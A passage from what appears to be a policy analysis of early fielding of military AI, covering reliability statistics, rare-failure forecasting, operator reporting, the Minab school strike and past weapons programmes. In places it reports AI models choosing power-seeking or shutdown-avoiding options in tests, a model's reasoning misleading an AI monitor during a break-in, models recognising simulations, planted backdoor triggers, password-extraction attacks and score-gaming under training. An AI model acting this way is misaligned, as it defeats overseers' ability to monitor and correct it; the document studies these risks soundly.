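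Early users will find that small group of faults quickly, and complaints will drop. The live dashboards that commanders are to use would show rapid improvement, even though almost all the rarest faults remained. For most faults discovered after software had been in use for a long time, Adams thought a typical customer would do better to wait for trouble than to install repairs in advance, since a repair can introduce new errors. This advice is sensible for customers who can tolerate the first failure.

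Wide use helps reveal rare faults. A fault that occurs about once in 5,000 years on one machine would occur about once a year across 5,000 machines running continuously. Use of GenAI.mil adds up in the same way, but it exposes the system only to faults that can arise in office work.

*Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2003) cites evidence that Adams's data fit a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the fault rates form a bell curve. If faults follow this pattern, the ceiling on the failure rate of complex software is two or three times lower than N/(e × t), but doubling the use still only halves it.

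Testing a command and control system gave similarly diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini estimated its average time to the next failure after each batch of repairs. Between the 40th and 130th failures, that estimate grew less than fourfold, while the total running time grew almost twelvefold. They also warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. They see no way to become confident that a repair has introduced no new fault except to run the program for a long time afterwards without the repair causing a failure. Frequent updates leave less time for such a run.

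### Requirements that no trial can confirm

Aircraft engineers face a much stricter version of the problem. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider a system that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

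Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also checked whether repairing faults as they appeared would make the task manageable. They extrapolated from an experiment in which engineers removed faults from a program one by one. To reach the required reliability, the engineers would have had to remove about 17 faults. Finding the last one would have taken an average of about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years of testing at 1,000 times the program's normal speed.

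Few people would demand such reliability from military AI. The strictest level that Khlaaf and West describe, one failure in 10,000 demands, would take 30,000 trials without a failure to support. Testers could run that many on a language model in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that faster computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible for software in general, and deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testers can establish. Testers must then establish whether the simulation is faithful and whether the method for judging each answer is reliable. With AI, they must also worry that the model will recognise the simulation and behave differently.

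Littlewood and Strigini also accept that a buyer might set a less demanding requirement when a system first enters service. They want the buyer to present this openly as a decision about acceptable risk, rather than overstate the technical evidence to justify it. In his AI memo, Hegseth comes close to presenting such a decision openly, but he doesn't name an acceptable failure rate.

### Forecasting from near misses

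The methods so far record each use as either a success or a failure, so a near-failure counts as a success. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each trial by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. If the model misbehaves in ten of 1,000 answers to the same request, that request has an elicitation probability of about 1 per cent. When the misbehaviour is one exact piece of text, testers can calculate this probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

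A test without a single failure still yields an elicitation probability for every request. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest and convert each probability p into a risk score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then plot the scores against the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with rare extremes, suggests that the highest scores will often lie close to a straight line. If Q is the score that one request in n reaches, the line is

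log(1/n) = a × Q + b

where a and b are constants fitted to the ten points. Extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger number of requests.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 1 per cent, and one in 1,000 has at least 10 per cent. From the first threshold to the second, −log p halves from 4.6 to 2.3. If the straight-line trend continues, it halves again each time the number of requests grows tenfold. One request in 10,000 should have a probability of at least 32 per cent, and one in 100,000 at least 56 per cent. The tester can therefore expect a deployment with 100,000 requests to include about one that makes the model fail more often than not, although no request in the test came near that.

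Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when predicting from 900 requests to 90,000. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they falsely reassure developers. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

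Jones and colleagues also tried the method on misaligned actions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job. One option in each question involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of choosing that option was wrong by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 where no prompt in the small test had pushed the probability above one half, which is when developers most need a forecast. Forecasts of how common the worst prompts would be were typically wrong by a factor of about eleven. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not reflect what it does when nobody gives it a list of options.

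This method lets testers estimate the risk of a failure before it happens, which avoids the main drawback of waiting for failures in use. Jones and colleagues suggest also using it during deployment, by tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far as a warning. An early-fielding programme that did this could learn from its near misses as well as its failures. But testers must first decide which behaviour to measure, and nobody would have known to measure the maintenance scheduler's bias before suspecting it. Repeating the same situation hundreds of times also takes much less time and computing for a written question than for an agent that works for hours.

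A deployment can be unsafe even if no single request is high-risk. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent.

### Why the forecasts can be too low

Jones and colleagues drew their test requests and their deployment requests from the same source, and did not study distribution shift. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens to the forecast when the test misses something. Chance in drawing a small sample usually makes the forecast a little too high. The forecast can also be wrong in either direction if the highest scores follow a curve instead of a straight line. The worst errors occur when deployment includes a rare kind of request that the test lacked. The line then describes only the ordinary requests, so the forecast is too low, sometimes by a great deal.

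They found forecasts that were too low in practice as well as in theory. They measured the probability that a model's reply to real user prompts, which a dataset had marked as toxic, would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

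Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that, in a large enough deployment, two sets of requests can look almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases. A vendor therefore can't show that an exercise represents a war just by showing that their data look alike overall.

To make the forecasts more accurate, they change the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large collection of requests at random into a small test set and a large mock deployment. They forecast the mock deployment's highest risks from the test set, measure the error, and adjust the model to reduce it. When they did this without restricting the adjustments, the forecasts improved but the model became more dangerous. Its highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent. Their main method therefore uses only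 adjustments that would lower a request's risk.

In the main experiment, a small language model had instructions never to reveal a password, and users tried to extract it. About 0.3 per cent of the prompts were an optimised attack, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords that were not used in training, the method cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. Training the model to leak less cut it by a factor of less than 6, although it lowered the highest risk about as much as the method did.

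Training for predictability did not consistently reduce error more than ordinary training. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid that occasionally contained traps. Training for predictability cut the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training to do the task well cut it by a factor of 15. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training for predictability, which changed the model very little, cut the error by a factor of about three.

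Training against a risk score can also teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first word of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from larger versions of the model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them, and the retrained model leaked it in none.

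For military use, the main difficulty is that the training collection already contained the rare attacks. The final test used new passwords but the same kinds of attack. Engineers could include jamming, impossible tasks and ambiguous orders in a similar collection, and might then get better forecasts for those conditions, but they could not include a trigger that an adversary had planted without their knowledge. Schwarzer and Niekum trained no model with more than 8 billion parameters, so nobody yet knows whether the method works on the much larger models that the Pentagon is buying. If it does, a vendor would probably have to repeat the training for each new release.

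## Whether operators notice and report failures

The value of a clean record depends heavily on how many failures operators report. To report a failure, somebody must notice that an output is wrong and then tell people who can do something about it. Either step can fail on its own. A pilot may see the same fault on every flight and never write it down, and even an excellent reporting system will receive nothing about a fault that nobody has seen. Commanders who confuse the two steps may urge crews to be more vigilant when the crews need somewhere to report faults.

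### Looking for something that is seldom there

People who check a good model's work spend nearly all their time looking at correct answers. Psychologists have studied a similar task, in which people search for a target that rarely appears. In 2005 the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people an artificial version of airport baggage screening. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found the same effect in searches for letters, road hazards, moving objects and signs of cancer in mammograms.

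Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that radiologists and US airport security officers miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, and calls the effect particularly stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners. Rarity may not explain all of the second figure, because people who carry weapons through airports usually try to hide them.

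Part of the cause may be habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that someone who has answered "nothing there" several hundred times in a row starts to give that answer too quickly. Wolfe's team tested seven changes, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right helped them find more of the rare targets. These bursts also produced more false alarms. Planting known failures among a model's real outputs would apply the same idea to AI.

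A more accurate model can still be safer overall, even if its checkers miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose a model gets half of 10,000 answers wrong and its checkers miss 7 per cent of the errors, so 350 get through. If a better model gets 1 per cent wrong and the checkers miss 30 per cent of those, only 30 get through. But early fielding relies on operators to find the remaining faults, and operators get worse at this as the model improves. Most of the failures that matter here would also be far rarer than 1 per cent.

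Checking a model is harder than these experiments in one way. A baggage screener knows what a knife looks like, whereas an operator may have no idea what form a model's next error will take. But an operator whose life depends on the answer has a better reason to look than a volunteer in a laboratory, and motivation does help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same. When reward and rarity conflicted, though, rarity had the stronger influence. A command could cheaply reward people who find faults.

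### Why a fluent wrong answer is harder to spot than a crash

A program crash stops the user's work, so even someone who knows nothing about the subject can see that something has gone wrong. A wrong answer from a language model is usually written in the same confident, well-formed prose as a right one, so the reader can tell almost nothing from its appearance and has to compare it with something else, such as the original document or a photograph. An omission is even harder to notice, because there is no false sentence to check.

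Checking a model's output can take as much work as the model saved. To check every line of US Transportation Command's automated morning report, staff would have to redo the work of the people who used to compile it. In practice staff will check a sample, or only the lines that look odd.

Suppose that staff fully check one answer in 50 and recognise 70 per cent of the errors in the answers they check. Each error then has a 1.4 per cent chance of being noticed, so on average about 71 errors will occur before anyone notices one. If the model makes this error once in 10,000 uses and troops use it 5,000 times a day, staff will take about 143 days on average to notice it. They would notice a crash that occurred at the same rate in about two days. If staff also report only half of the errors they notice, and the Pentagon replaces the model after 30 days, the chance that anybody reports the fault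 before then is about one in ten.

Operators also learn from experience to check less. Each time they verify an answer and find nothing wrong, checking seems a little less worthwhile. That inference is reasonable for common errors but poor for rare ones, and it can lead even diligent operators into automation bias. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their software in much this way. Time pressure adds to the problem. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former State Department official, said that military operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review intelligence on each target, as O'Connor reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

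Language models can also explain their answers, which may make a wrong answer more convincing. When Anthropic tested an AI monitor on Mythos 5's break-in, the model's written reasoning misled the monitor. This only suggests that people might be misled too. But an analyst who reads a plausible explanation of why a building is a barracks may see less reason to check the building.

None of this checking would expose the hypothetical maintenance scheduler, because staff could examine one in 50 of its recommendations very carefully and approve every one they examined.

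### The F-35 resets that pilots left out

The F-35's mission systems, the electronics a pilot uses to find and attack targets, sometimes become unstable in flight, and the pilot has to restart them. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, from the test office's fiscal 2025 annual report, warns that this could have severe consequences in combat. Pilots can hardly fail to notice these resets, since they carry them out, but they have "historically underreported" them in debriefings after landing, and the logistics system that tracks maintenance problems cannot log them automatically. As a result, the aircraft's reliability figures don't accurately reflect how unstable its mission systems are.

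The US services had received 812 F-35s by the end of September 2025, so too little flying can't explain the pilots' silence. DOT&E gives no reason for it, but there is a plausible one. If the restart works, the problem has gone by the time the aircraft lands, and a pilot who has done it many times may think of it as part of flying an F-35. Users of language models do something similar when they notice a bad answer, reword the question and carry on, and the engineers never hear of the failure.

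The logistics system does not supply an independent count of resets, so nobody can calculate how many go unreported. Most AI tools in the field also lack an independent count of failures. A dashboard that relies on operators' complaints could therefore show reliability improving when users have only grown used to the faults.

People whose job is to report faults do report them. In fiscal 2025 the F-35's operational test team wrote 17 deficiency reports on one version of the aircraft's software, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the reports concerned features that had worked in earlier versions. Test pilots may be no more observant than squadron pilots, but reporting faults is part of their job rather than an extra task at the end of a long day.

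DOT&E has recommended in four consecutive annual reports that the logistics system's replacement record reset automatically, which suggests that even a well-documented gap in reporting can go unfixed for years.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Other counts are higher. The Pentagon has neither formally accepted responsibility nor released its internal review. The public account of the causes comes mainly from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists, and it could change if the review is released.

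The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. American targeting data did not reflect the change.

Twenty-five U.S. senators wrote to Hegseth on 13 July 2026, citing press reports that an American analyst had noted as early as 2019, about six years before the strike, that the site seemed to have become a school. But the analyst entered the remark in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the authoritative database planners use to develop targets. Reviewers looked at the site several more times in the following years, and nobody updated the database. Later in July, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked Hegseth what formal procedures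 analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens to a target after they raise one.

Planners had another chance to catch the mistake. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's finding that officials had received repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Two of the sources quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that people would also have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours.

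Maven's role is less clear. O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the reported causes, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Defense One argued in March 2026 that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps. Semafor's sources blamed human error. They said that the compound was a deliberate target, probably from a list the military had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that doesn't show that the compound was among them.

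These accounts are compatible. A tool that gives the same reviewers more targets leaves them less time for each, even if it had no part in choosing those targets. Ten reviewers working 12 hours a day for two days would have about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. That might be enough time to confirm that a building is still at the location listed in the database, but not to check whether the database identifies the building correctly. Over-reliance on Maven therefore remains plausible, though the evidence for stale data and ignored warnings is much more specific.

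Staff cuts are also hard to assess as a cause. During 2025 the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine, and the Pentagon scrapped a database of civilian harm, according to a report shared with The Intercept (2026). At Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, the team that dealt with civilian casualties went from ten officers to one. Adm. Brad Cooper, who heads the command, told senators that most of the others had moved to new posts there and still helped to prevent civilian deaths. Current and former staff of the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a fuller team would have prevented casualties in Iran, but they were more confident that it would have meant immediate inquiries afterwards.

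On the evidence reported so far, stale data and weak checking led to the strike on the school, and neither is misalignment. A perfectly aligned model that relied on the same database entry would have passed on the same mistake. The strike is therefore not evidence that models in Maven pursue the wrong goals, but it does show how the people and databases around a model handled an error much simpler to understand than misalignment would be.

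### Learning from a first catastrophe

Within a week, according to Cohen, the first two stages of the military's standard battle damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible, and there were already signs that outdated intelligence was partly to blame. In the third stage, analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency would normally review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. As of early July nobody had ordered that review, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a strike of this importance. An independent investigator interviewed those involved, but Central Command restricted the results to a handful of officers, even though commanders who were still launching strikes could have used them to avoid similar mistakes.

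A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, that the two could not run together, and that the investigation took longer because the failures went back years. One of Cohen's sources said the two could run together. The source suspected that leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassment like the one in 2025, when the same agency's assessment contradicted President Trump's claim to have obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director later lost his job, which could have discouraged analysts from reporting bad news, whatever the reason for his dismissal.

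Even a full investigation would have come after most of the strikes. American forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the war's first month, and the investigator submitted an initial report in April. By mid-May the number of strikes had passed 13,600, so about 95 per cent of them took place before commanders could have read the report. In a fast war, most of a system's use may come before anyone has learned from its first failure.

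The command also learned from very few cases. In May, Cooper testified that the school was the only civilian casualty incident he knew of in the whole campaign. The New York Times' *A Top U.S. Commander Dismisses Reports of Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) reports that Airwars had recorded at least 300 incidents, and that the newspaper itself had verified damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare facilities. Cooper conceded that his staff had investigated none of the incidents documented by the newspaper and human rights groups, although Pentagon policy requires an initial review of every reported civilian casualty. A spokesman said other preliminary reviews would follow.

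These numbers don't give an error rate for Maven. Many of the casualties resulted from large bombs dropped on crowded areas, not from mistaken identity, and Israel was also bombing Iran. But reviewers would have had to examine the incidents to know which involved a targeting error. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides. The Intercept reports that the Pentagon is developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments of civilian harm. This could help a small staff get through more cases, but somebody would have to check the assistant's conclusions too.

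Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, the company that makes Maven, have made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The command has also added more publicly available information to the targeting process and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

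These changes are what advocates of field-then-iterate acquisition expect, and they came within seven months. Tools that look for signs of civilian use might well have identified a school that was visible in public data. But more warnings help only if commanders act on them, and in February commanders reportedly bypassed warnings they already had. Maven also still can't correct an outdated entry in the authoritative database. The stronger review procedures seem to address the reported causes more directly than the new software does, provided commanders follow them when they are in a hurry.

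The command did not have to stop using Maven while it made these changes. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson points out that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account after grave civilian harm. In the month after the strike, the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding. OpenAI, by contrast, paused its long-running model after far less serious incidents. Commanders in the middle of a war may have been right to keep using Maven, but they had to decide without the evidence a full review would have supplied.

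Outsiders can't tell whether the changes match the causes. AP (2026) noted that there was still no final accounting by early July, more than 120 days after the strike, although the military had evidence almost immediately. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. The elections were on 3 November, and O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings were still unreleased.

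Misalignment would be harder to learn from than the strike on the school. A destroyed school is visible from space, and journalists soon found video that pointed to an American missile. If a model quietly slanted a report or ignored an intrusion, outsiders would have much less to find. Investigators might also reasonably stop at the first sufficient explanation, such as an outdated database. Anthropic had to revise its first diagnosis of its models' break-ins even though it had complete transcripts.

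### Errors that trained people do catch

Operators do catch errors. The 2019 analyst noticed one, as did the soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps who saw Maven do worse when the weather changed, and the security staff at UK AISI who spotted data leaving a test system. In most of the military cases with a known history, including the faulty identification equipment behind the 2003 Patriot shootings, somebody noticed the problem in good time, but the information didn't reach a person with the authority and the will to act on it.

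That record is biased, though, because it leaves out errors that nobody noticed. In each of the successes, people also had a source of information that did not depend on the system that was wrong. The analyst was judging the site itself rather than the database's description of it. The soldiers were on practice ranges where somebody knew the positions of the targets, and they had permission to turn the software off. UK AISI's staff were watching network traffic rather than relying on the model's account of what it was doing.

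Commands can help operators notice and report more failures. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* indicates that some people are better than others at finding rare targets, so commands could select checkers for this ability. They could also reward people for finding faults and give them time to look. But these systems appeal largely because they need fewer people, and some of the people Maven made unnecessary in a targeting cell would have been in a position to see that something was wrong.

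Even skilled and attentive operators can notice a failure only if it contradicts something else they can see. For the snow-covered trucks, they can check the photograph. For the cyber-defence agent with a planted trigger, they need a separate sensor that detects the intrusion the agent ignored. If the agent has replaced the other sensors, its operators will see no sign of the intrusion.

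## What happened in weapons programmes built in increments

Israeli air defenders had an independent check of this kind in early 1991, when Iraq was firing Scud ballistic missiles at their country. They had attached portable data recorders to their Patriot batteries, and the recordings showed that the radar's aim drifted further the longer a battery ran. The US Army received the data and corrected the software within five days. Nine days later, the same fault led to the deaths of 28 American soldiers at a base the correction had not yet reached.

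Engineers have improved Patriot and several other American weapons in steps while troops used or tested them. The records of these weapons show which faults appeared in use, how quickly they appeared, and whether the repairs lasted, though none of the weapons was an AI model of the kind the Pentagon is now buying.

### Patriot's clock

Patriot's designers expected it to shoot down Soviet aircraft flying over Europe at up to about twice the speed of sound. They also expected crews to stay in one place for only a few hours, to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, crews stayed in place for long periods and faced Scuds travelling at about five times the speed of sound. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that the effect of a small timing error in the software grew with both the target's speed and how long the system had been running.

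When the radar detects a possible Scud, the software predicts where the missile will be next and examines only that part of the sky, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the software converted the count into seconds using only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the result was slightly too low. The shortfall was about one ten-millionth of a second per tick, or 0.0034 seconds for every hour the battery ran. At a Scud's speed, that moved the range gate by about 7 metres an hour.

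The office that maintained the software received the Israeli data on 11 February. The range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours, and officials there told GAO that Patriot can't track a Scud once the shift reaches 50 per cent. Because the shift grows in proportion to running time, a battery would become useless against Scuds after

8 hours × 50 / 20 = 20 hours

Army officials did not do this calculation at the time. They assumed that other crews weren't running their batteries continuously for eight hours or more. Even so, they released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not specify a length. Restarting a battery takes no more than 90 seconds and resets the clock to zero, so a crew that knew about the 20-hour limit could have protected itself.

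On 25 February the battery defending the air base at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours. Its range gate was off by nearly 700 metres, and it did not engage the incoming Scud, which hit an Army barracks. The corrected software arrived the next day. It had been released ten days earlier, but the Army had to arrange air and ground transport during the war.

Until 16 February, the response to the Patriot fault went as advocates of early fielding would hope. The fault first appeared as a loss of accuracy, the Israelis recorded it, and engineers corrected it in days. The repair seems to have worked, since GAO checked the new calculation and the Army later ran an endurance test to look for other problems caused by long running. But neither the repair nor a usable warning reached the crew that needed it. The Pentagon can now send software over a network, which would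 probably have saved the soldiers at Dhahran, although a ship whose communications an enemy had cut would still have to wait. A faster network also would not have corrected the Army's mistaken belief about how its crews were using Patriot.

American commanders supplied no recordings because they feared that connecting their portable recorders might shut the system down. Without recordings, heavy use could easily have failed to expose the fault. Crews could have run a battery a thousand times for four hours each without losing a Scud to the clock error, but a single run of more than 20 hours was enough to lose one. Each of the six wartime software changes also meant switching a battery off for at least an hour or two. This reset the clock, so frequent updates could have hidden the fault for longer. The Israelis' recordings revealed the fault because they measured how far the aim had drifted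 while Patriot was still working. Jones and colleagues' forecasts from near misses use the same idea.

### Spiral development becomes policy

In 2001 the Pentagon made spiral development its preferred way of acquiring weapons. It had previously tried to meet the whole requirement with the first version, which usually took more than ten years for a complex weapon, according to *Evolutionary Acquisition and Spiral Development in DOD Programs* (2006), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. Under the new policy, a first version might meet only 50 or 60 per cent of the requirement. Officials wanted to equip troops sooner, learn from them, and add new technology as it became available. Hegseth made much the same case in 2025, though his "85% solution" starts with a more complete version.

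GAO welcomed the policy in 2003 but wanted stronger controls. The Pentagon had not specified what a programme must have learned about its design before moving to the next stage, which allowed officials to accept "significant unknowns" as reasonable risks. The Congressional Research Service warned that Congress might later have no original target to judge a programme against. Supporters replied that the older long-range estimates had given Congress only the illusion of understanding what it was buying. That reply is fair about budgets but doesn't help with faults, because if nobody has said what the first version must do, its managers can describe almost any shortfall as work planned for the second.

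### Global Hawk and Predator

The development of two surveillance drones, Global Hawk and Predator, was close to a controlled trial of the policy. Both began as demonstration projects in 1994 and proved useful in combat, and the Air Force went on to develop a larger version of each. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2006) compares the results.

The Air Force first planned to buy Global Hawks much like the demonstrators and to add better sensors as they became ready. In 2002 it switched to a bigger aircraft and decided to develop the sensors, design the airframe, test it and manufacture it in overlapping stages. GAO calls this a high-risk spiral development strategy. Production began in July 2004, before a prototype of the larger aircraft had flown. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2004) warned a few months later that several critical technologies were immature and would not be tested on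 the new aircraft until late in the programme.

Engineers had expected the new design to be very similar to the old one. Within a year they had made more than 2,000 changes to 1,400 drawings, and more than half the changes were major. The company building the tail scrapped seven of its first eight main structural parts. By January 2006 the expected cost per aircraft had risen by 73 per cent, to $130.5 million, and the Air Force had cut its order from 63 to 51.

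Predator's managers first drew up a plan for the larger Predator B that resembled Global Hawk's, but senior Air Force leaders intervened and insisted on smaller steps, each with its own decision points. Commanders were asking for many new features, so a group of executives called Task Force Arnold decided which ones the programme could take on. In the programme's first two years, the expected cost per aircraft rose by 11 per cent and the order stayed at 63.

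The Predator and Global Hawk drones both showed faults in use. The Air Force had put the original Predator into production without the usual design phase, and later had to set up a team to fix reliability and support problems. Combat deployments gave Global Hawk a test that GAO calls valuable and realistic, but they also raised the programme's costs and delayed it. The programmes differed mainly in how much they tried to change at once and in whether the next version was tested before production. By 2006 the Air Force had built and flown Predator B, but it planned to buy almost half of the new, larger Global Hawks before flight-testing a production model.

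The comparison is limited because the larger Global Hawk was more ambitious than Predator B, which was still early in development, and because GAO mostly measured cost and schedule, neither of which would reveal a rare fault. Predator's success also required a slower schedule. The revised plan extended production by five years and delayed the first operational units by three, which does not fit Hegseth's call for speed.

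### Interceptors with nothing to intercept

The Pentagon also applied spiral development to Ground-based Midcourse Defense, a system of interceptors meant to destroy long-range missiles aimed at the United States. According to GAO, a 2002 presidential directive called for the first deployments in 2004. The Missile Defense Agency got equipment into place faster than planned, but by the end of 2005 it had fielded only 10 of the 20 interceptors it had promised. GAO could not verify how well the system performed because flight tests were running late. The agency had fielded the interceptors before testing the whole system end to end, and GAO questioned the performance of some of them because the programme had neglected quality control.

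The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon responded to such criticism by saying it could test missile defences under real conditions only after building and deploying them. The argument has some merit, since nobody can test a whole network of radars, communications and silos until it exists. But no enemy has ever fired a missile for these interceptors to stop. Crews can maintain them for decades without learning whether they would hit anything, so the number of flight tests is the relevant measure of experience, however long the interceptors have been in service.

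Flight tests revealed a serious design fault in a newer type of interceptor, but only while production was under way. The agency delivered 12 of them before it halted deliveries in 2011, even though both of the type's flight tests had failed. According to GAO findings reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the cost of proving the new type in flight tests rose from $236 million to about $1 billion. The Center also quotes a later GAO finding that producing interceptors before completing their tests contributed to a delay of six and a half years and about $1.75 billion in extra cost.

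Programmes did not always repair the faults they found. *More Problems with U.S. Missile Defense Interceptors*, by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that the Missile Defense Agency did not plan to fix thruster and other problems in interceptors that were already in service or soon would be, because it wanted to keep to its schedule. The agency said that commanders could make up for poor reliability by launching more interceptors at each target. In fiscal 2019 it tested two interceptors against one target, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020).

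Launching more interceptors raises the chance of a hit if they fail independently. If each has an even chance of hitting, the chance that at least one of four hits is 94 per cent. But if all four share a design fault that makes them miss, launching four is no better than launching one. Copies of an AI model share their faults in the same way. A headquarters that ran the same question through four copies might catch a random error, but would get little protection against a tendency that all four have.

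### Thirteen versions of one F-35 release

The F-35 fighter's software has a longer record of repeated repair. Test pilots fly a version, engineers fix the problems they find, and the pilots fly again, in a cycle that DOT&E calls "fly-fix-fly". The table compares the last three releases for the computers that most of the fleet uses, as of the end of September 2025.

| Release | Versions planned | Versions needed | Planned release | Actual release | Months from first test flight to release | All planned capabilities? |
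|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 | 13 | Yes |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 | 13 | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | Not yet released | More than 45 | No |

The first two releases were tolerable for a complicated aircraft, but the process stalled on 30R08. Engineers were still producing a new version about every three and a half months, close to the 90-day cycle on which the 18th Airborne Corps improved Maven, so a slow cycle doesn't explain the difference.

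Regressions explain part of it. DOT&E takes the many regressions among the testers' 17 deficiency reports as a sign that developers had not done enough integration testing or regression testing, which means repeating old tests on new software. Some arithmetic shows how quickly regressions add to the work. If engineers start with N faults, and each repair creates m new faults on average, the number of repairs they need in order to clear them all is

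N / (1 − m)

Starting from 20 faults, they need about 22 repairs if m is 0.1, 40 if it is 0.5, and 200 if it is 0.9. If m reaches 1, they never finish. DOT&E doesn't estimate m for the F-35, but the number of regressions suggests it was well above zero.

The programme was also trying to repair the software for its existing computers while developing software for their replacements, and DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, from the previous year's annual report, concludes that it could not do both at once. An AI vendor that must keep an older model running for the military while training its next one could face a similar conflict.

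Nearly all the trouble with 30R08 came before its release, and operational testers kept the faults from reaching ordinary squadrons. In February 2024 they halted their testing, citing two critical deficiencies and unstable software, and in October they lifted the halt only partly. They later found the most recent version more stable and began full operational testing in September 2025. Iteration may still produce a good release, but it will be years late and lack some planned features.

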